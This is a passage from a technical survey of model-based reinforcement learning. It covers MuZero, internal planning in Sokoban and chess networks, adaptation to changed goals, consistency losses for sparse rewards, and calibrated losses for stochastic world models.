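The two views may also overlap, because a network can learn to look ahead internally. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC network that plays Sokoban. They trained simple classifiers to predict from its internal activity which way it would later push a box off each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move, and the network sometimes dropped a route that was blocked.

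The researchers then changed the network's internal activity to represent a longer route than the one the network preferred. Making this change in the last layer caused the agent to take the longer route in 98.8% of tests, and to push a box along a longer route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. So the plans affected the agent's behaviour, although nobody had given it a forward model or a search procedure.

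In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a network of the same type builds its plans. Some of its connections extend a route by one square in the direction of a push, forward from a box or backward from a target, and others stop the route at walls. These connections encode part of the rules for how boxes move, so the network contains part of a forward model even though its training did not require one.

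A better representation in MuZero might itself include some lookahead, so a policy that plays well without tree search may still be planning. Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC network as MuZero's dynamics function in Sokoban, so some planning could have happened within a single step of the learned model, but they did not test for it.

There is similar evidence from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained in the same way as AlphaZero, whose policy network plays strongly even without search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that this network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about alternative lines of play.

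Internal lookahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's policy network favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Signs of lookahead were still present, but the later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers weakened that bias, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

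In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move its policy chose. An explicit search that compared the two positions would therefore usually correct the policy's mistake, whereas in Sokoban the value function misled breadth-first search. But Leela's tree search also uses the policy as its prior, so it may give few simulations to a winning move that the policy has rejected.

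## When predicting reward is not enough

MuZero learns one game at a time, with fixed scoring and a huge amount of play. A model trained only to predict rewards, values and policies has more trouble when the goal changes or rewards are rare. Random outcomes can also cause trouble, depending on how the model represents them.

### When the goal changes

In the corridor with a lamp, a model that left out the lamp was enough to find the exit. Now suppose the reward for leaving is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Leaving ends the episode either way. The lamp is on half the time, at random.

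An agent that can see the lamp should leave cell 4 when the lamp is on. When it is off, the agent should step back to cell 3 and return for another look, which takes two steps. If $W$ is its expected return on arriving in cell 4, then with $\gamma = 0.9$

$$W = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2\, W \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W \approx 0.84$$

At best, the five-state model learns that leaving gives an average reward of 0.5. Its planner leaves at once and gets that average. A longer search would not help, because no plan in this model can depend on the lamp. The ten-state model needs only the new reward function, since its transitions are still correct.

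MuZero could learn to represent the lamp, because its rewards would now depend on the lamp, but it would need new experience to do so. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, gives this as a main reason to learn dynamics separately from goals, since the same model can then be used for a new task without relearning how the environment works.

A new goal causes this problem only when it depends on something the model left out. If the reward moved to the other end of the corridor, for example, the five-state model would still contain all the necessary information. Yu and colleagues therefore propose that developers state in advance which policies, values and outcomes a model is supposed to get right, an agreement they call a "decision contract".

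### What an agent with many goals must know

It is hard to specify in advance what a model must predict when the agent should handle almost any goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, whether or not anyone trained it to predict them.

In their setting, a goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as "reach cell 3" or "be in cell 4 at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent chooses its actions deterministically and sees the whole state. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and rules that do not change, and every state can be reached from every other. The last condition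 rules out games such as Sokoban, where some moves cannot be undone.

The proof recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose that moving right from cell 3 works 70% of the time. The agent must try this move 100 times, and its first action commits it to a bet that the move will work either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. It achieves its goal if the bet is right. A competent agent bets on "more than 50" when $k$ is 50 and "at most 90" when $k$ is 90. It switches near $k = 70$, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

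The estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with a failure rate of 50%. Raising $n$ to $10{,}001$ lowers the perfect agent's maximum error to 0.0065. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If $P = 0.001$ and $n = 101$, the error can be 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about such events.

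Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with a single goal. Richens and colleagues note that determining the transition function requires the agent's policy for several goals. They also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state while its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. Likewise, the original corridor agent plays perfectly, but its behaviour does not depend on how often the lamp switches. The theorem is therefore compatible with MuZero's success at individual games. It also agrees with the result of Grimm and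 colleagues that the more functions a model must get right, the less it can differ from the environment, since each new goal adds values to predict.

Here, "contain" means only that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities. The proof does not show that the agent computes with them. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything.

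*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that flips a coin on every bet succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that goals offering two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, roughly as $\log n / n$.

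Cifuentes's extension to agents that cannot see the whole state is harder to interpret, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and because nothing penalises delay. After its first action, the best agent in the proof moves at random until it has made the required attempts. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false, and that goals defined by what the agent observes would not require it to know the underlying states.

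### Adapting to a changed reward

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested a much smaller change of goal. Their environment has two exits at opposite ends. At first one pays 4 and the other pays 2, and the agent trains until it reliably heads for the first. The researchers then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and start the agent so close to that exit that it can't get away. It therefore learns about the new reward without revisiting the rest of the environment. Finally they place it in the middle. An agent that plans with a good model should go straight to the exit that pays 2.

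Regret measures how much more training the agent needed. It is the fraction of failed test episodes summed over the training steps, so an agent that failed every test for 1,000 steps and then passed them all would have a regret of 1,000. In a 25×4 grid, a method that learned a table of one-step transitions and replanned fully after every step had a regret of zero. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of 14,920.

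MuZero was in between. On a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, its regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120 depending on its settings, and it did best with moderate random noise in its search prior. Sarsa(λ) had a regret of 7,300, so MuZero's model carried over something useful, but van Seijen and colleagues were surprised that it fell short of the ideal in such a simple task.

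A further test in the grid suggests a reason. It compared a one-step model with models that predict where the agent will be two or five steps later if it follows its usual policy after the first action.

| Model | Regret when learning the second task from scratch | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

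The longer predictions helped the agent learn a single task but made it much worse at adapting. A five-step prediction learned while the agent was heading for the first exit includes four moves towards that exit, so it is misleading once the agent should go elsewhere. (The one-step model's regret wasn't zero because its planner updated only the current state's value at each step.) MuZero's dynamics function takes each action as an input, so it does not have this exact flaw, but its value targets depend on the policy. In earlier tests, its model also evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly.

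A model that predicts states does not necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) ran a simplified version of the test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn to predict future observations. Both systems had to steer a two-jointed arm to one of two targets, working from images, and neither adapted.

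The cause was DreamerV2's stored experience. When it kept all the old data, it continued to overestimate the reward at the first target, because most of its examples came from before the change. Clearing the old data let it learn the new reward correctly, but its reward predictions for the rest of the space became completely wrong. Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned about situations that no longer appear in training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

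An agent can also fail because of how it plans with its model. Wan and colleagues compared two agents that learned the same kind of one-step table. One updated the value of a randomly chosen state at each step and adapted. The other updated only the value of the state it was in, so while it was confined near the first exit, its values for states elsewhere stayed out of date. They believe a similar weakness explains part of MuZero's result, because MuZero also updates values only for states on the paths it has taken.

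*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a remedy for the data problem. When a new transition arrives, the method deletes the oldest stored transition from the same neighbourhood, instead of the oldest one overall. This quickly removes outdated rewards while keeping data about places the agent hasn't visited lately. A network identifies neighbouring states by learning to give similar codes to states one action apart. The change substantially improved adaptation in PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna. However, the network learns the neighbourhoods from random play, which may not cover enough of a harder environment.

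An agent also has to discover that something has changed. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested DreamerV2 in grid worlds whose rules changed partway through. It adapted when a different key began to open the door and when harmless lava became dangerous. But when dangerous lava became safe, opening a shortcut, DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. The agent could observe the change only by stepping on the lava, and a model that has correctly learned the old rule gives an agent little reason to try that.

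### When rewards are rare

MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. A model trained to predict the next state can learn from every step, even before the first reward.

EfficientZero, a version of MuZero from 2021, added such a target without predicting pixels. After imagining some steps, the model compares its hidden state with the one it gets by encoding the real observation from that moment. MuZero leaves out exactly this comparison. In the notation used for MuZero, a simple form of this consistency loss is

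$$\big\|\, s^k - \mathrm{sg}\big[h(o_1, \dots, o_{t+k})\big] \,\big\|^2$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the encoded observation as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction. Otherwise the network could easily reduce the loss by encoding every observation the same way. MuZero's hidden state for Atari contains 9,216 numbers, so this loss would add 9,216 targets per step to the one reward, one value and one policy that MuZero already predicts.

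*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, tested the system with each of its three additions removed in turn, giving the agent only 100,000 steps to learn a game. The full system did better than any of the reduced versions. Removing the consistency loss, which trains the model to predict the next hidden state, made the results much worse in all the games tested. This loss also used randomly altered copies of the images, but removing the alterations made little difference, so the gain came mainly from the prediction.

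This seems to conflict with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations hardly changed its final scores. The amount of experience probably explains the difference, because reconstruction mostly helped early in training, and an agent limited to 100,000 steps is still at that stage.

Later systems have kept the idea, including TD-MPC2, which searches a learned model three steps ahead. It has no decoder to reconstruct observations and trains its model on rewards and values together with a consistency loss. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that such a loss lets the model learn meaningful transitions before the value function is accurate. In their tests on simulated humanoid robots, agents achieved almost nothing without the consistency loss.

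A consistency loss still allows the hidden state to leave out information. If the encoder ignores the corridor's lamp, the target omits it too, so the model can match the target perfectly without predicting the lamp. The loss therefore can't guarantee that the model will suit a new goal, although it helps the model learn faster from few rewards.

Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, tried to get more from the existing predictions. They required the model and the value function to agree with each other along imagined rollouts. Suppose the value function gives an imagined state 0.5, while the model predicts no immediate reward and a next state worth 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value should be $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Dyna would adjust only the value function to close the gap. The researchers adjusted the model as well, and compared three ways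 of doing it:

- The "direct" update treats 0.81 as fixed and moves the 0.5 towards it.
- The "reverse" update treats 0.5 as fixed and changes the predicted reward and next state to fit.
- The "residual" update moves both sides.

In small random environments, an agent estimating the values of a random policy learned faster with the direct update than with Dyna. The residual update was ineffective and the reverse update was harmful. When the agent also had to choose actions, the differences were smaller, but the direct update still finished best. It also let a MuZero-like agent learn from less experience in Atari games, Sokoban and Go.

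However, agreement between predictions can't replace a missing reward. A model that predicts zero reward and zero value everywhere is perfectly self-consistent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore always combine their update with training on real experience. Once an agent has found a reward, self-consistency can help spread that information to other states.

### When outcomes are random

MuZero's model predicts a single next hidden state, even when an action can have several outcomes. A stochastic model can represent those outcomes by predicting probabilities and drawing samples from them. However, Voelcker and colleagues prove that the usual way of training on values can fail with such a model, even with unlimited data.

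Suppose an action leads to state B, worth 1, with probability 0.6 and otherwise to state A, worth 0. Its average value is 0.6. A stochastic model predicts B with probability $q$. Training draws an outcome from the model, compares its value with the value of the state the agent really reached, and squares the difference. The difference is 1 when one is A and the other is B, and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is

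$$0.6\,(1-q) + 0.4\,q = 0.6 - 0.2\,q$$

The true model, with $q = 0.6$, has a loss of 0.48. A model that always predicts B has a loss of 0.40, the lowest possible, so training moves towards it. The trained model then gives the action a value of 1 instead of 0.6. If a safe alternative is worth 0.8, the agent will reject it and lose 0.2 on average.

The loss is misleading because it penalises the model for the variation in its own samples. For this example, that variation is $q(1-q)$. Voelcker and colleagues estimate it by drawing several outcomes from the model, and subtract it:

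$$0.6 - 0.2\,q - q(1-q) \;=\; (q - 0.6)^2 + 0.24$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the correct value. The 0.24 comes from the environment's randomness, which no model can remove. A loss that only correct models can minimise is called calibrated.

MuZero also has a problem when its model is stochastic, because it uses the same loss to train its value function. The model may predict A when the agent actually reached B, and training then raises the value of A towards B's. Even with a perfect model, both values drift towards 0.6, and the agent can no longer tell the good outcome from the bad one. Subtracting the variation corrects only the average over outcomes, not the value of each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary loss, computed on single states without a predicted step, for the value function.

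The original MuZero avoids both problems because its model is deterministic. The loss is then calibrated even when the environment is random, because the model only has to output one hidden state worth 0.6. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a suitable deterministic model exists for one-step value predictions whenever the states form a connected continuum and the encoding, values and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough. The proof does not show that training will find this model. The model also still has the limits of averaged states, so it may fail if the values later change. In 2022, Antonoglou and colleagues extended MuZero with a stochastic model but did not change the loss to allow for it.

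Adding a consistency loss to a deterministic model can conflict with training it to predict value. In a random environment, the consistency loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of the possible next encodings. For example, suppose a vehicle passes a tree on the left or right with equal chance, and these outcomes are encoded as −1 and +1. Both have a value of 1, but their average, 0, is the encoding for driving into the tree. The conflict disappears only if the value of an average encoding always equals the average of the values, which requires a value function that is linear in the encoding, up to a constant.

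Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Voelcker and colleagues generated 1,000 small random environments for each setting and had the agent estimate the values of a fixed policy. The correction made no difference when the environment was nearly deterministic. In more random environments, combining the corrected loss with an ordinary loss for values reliably gave the lowest error. They then trained agents to control simulated humanoids and dogs. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance for the humanoids but mattered less for the dogs.

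A stochastic model did better than a deterministic one for the dogs, even though the simulator has no randomness, while a deterministic model did best for the humanoids. One suggested reason for the dog result is that the value function can't exploit a stochastic model's errors as easily.

### When most of the observation is irrelevant

The problems so far have been reasons to predict more than reward, but irrelevant detail is a reason to predict less. Van Seijen and colleagues measured its effect in their grid by adding a random variable that affected neither the movement nor the rewards, but multiplied the number of states by five. For the method with a one-step table and full replanning, the regret of learning the task from scratch rose from 7,290 to 32,980. The agent had to learn what each move does five times, once for each value of the added variable.

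The larger model was a disadvantage only while the agent was learning it. Once the agent had learned it fully, it adapted to the changed reward with no regret, as before. The problem lasted longer with a weak planner that updated only the current state's value. Its regret after the change rose from 1,720 to 15,670 when irrelevant variation multiplied the number of states by ten.

Doubling the number of states also nearly doubled the regret of Sarsa(λ), from 30,090 to 56,800. Sarsa(λ) has no model, so the experiment doesn't isolate state prediction as the cause. Any method that keeps a separate table entry for every state will do worse when the states include irrelevant detail. A representation that ignores this detail helps, but a reward-relevant model has to learn that representation from rewards that may be scarce.

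Unlike a table that can grow to hold everything, a network of limited size has to leave something out. Voelcker and colleagues imposed this restriction in random environments by giving each model too few parameters to represent all the transitions. Models trained to match the full transition probabilities predicted values less accurately than models trained with the corrected value loss, except where the environment was nearly deterministic. This supports the earlier Four Rooms result of Grimm and colleagues, although Voelcker and colleagues supplied the true rewards and evaluated only one policy. Real images contain far more distracting detail than either experiment, so trying to predict everything could reduce value accuracy much more there.

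A network can also focus too narrowly on the relevant details. In the key-and-door grid, the network trained only on the relevant numbers almost always failed.

### Combining the targets

Current designs mostly fall between predicting only reward and predicting everything about the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which asks what an agent needs to act across many environments, does not require the model to capture every aspect of its environment. In the general design Oh describes, the model encodes each observation into a compact state, predicts how that state will change, and can decode the state back into an observation. The compact state is meant to keep what matters for the task and drop the rest.

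Training that scores a decoder on every pixel penalizes the model for dropping any detail. A consistency loss lets the encoder drop details without penalty, including some that a later task may need. The relative weights of the training targets therefore affect what the model keeps. When the task is fixed and rewards are frequent, there is a good case for giving reward and value most of the weight. If the agent will get new goals, its model needs to keep more of the state.

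The choice also affects how easily people can check the model. A decoder shows what the model predicts, and Oh lists interpretation as one of its purposes. MuZero has no decoder linking its hidden states to observations. Even a decoder trained afterwards, like the one Guei and colleagues used, is hard to interpret. If the ball is missing from its picture, the model may have dropped the ball or the decoder may have failed to find it. Richens and colleagues similarly note that when a supervised tool reads knowledge from a network's internal activity, that knowledge may be in the agent, in the tool, or partly in each. Their own method needs only the agent's choices, but the agent must be able to pursue many goals, so the method could not be used on a MuZero agent trained for one game.

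Balloch instead built the link into the model by requiring it to predict from its hidden state whether certain named facts are true, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On a set of recorded robot tasks, these predictions were right 91.9% of the time on average. A person can read them without reconstructing the whole image, but they cover only the facts that somebody named.
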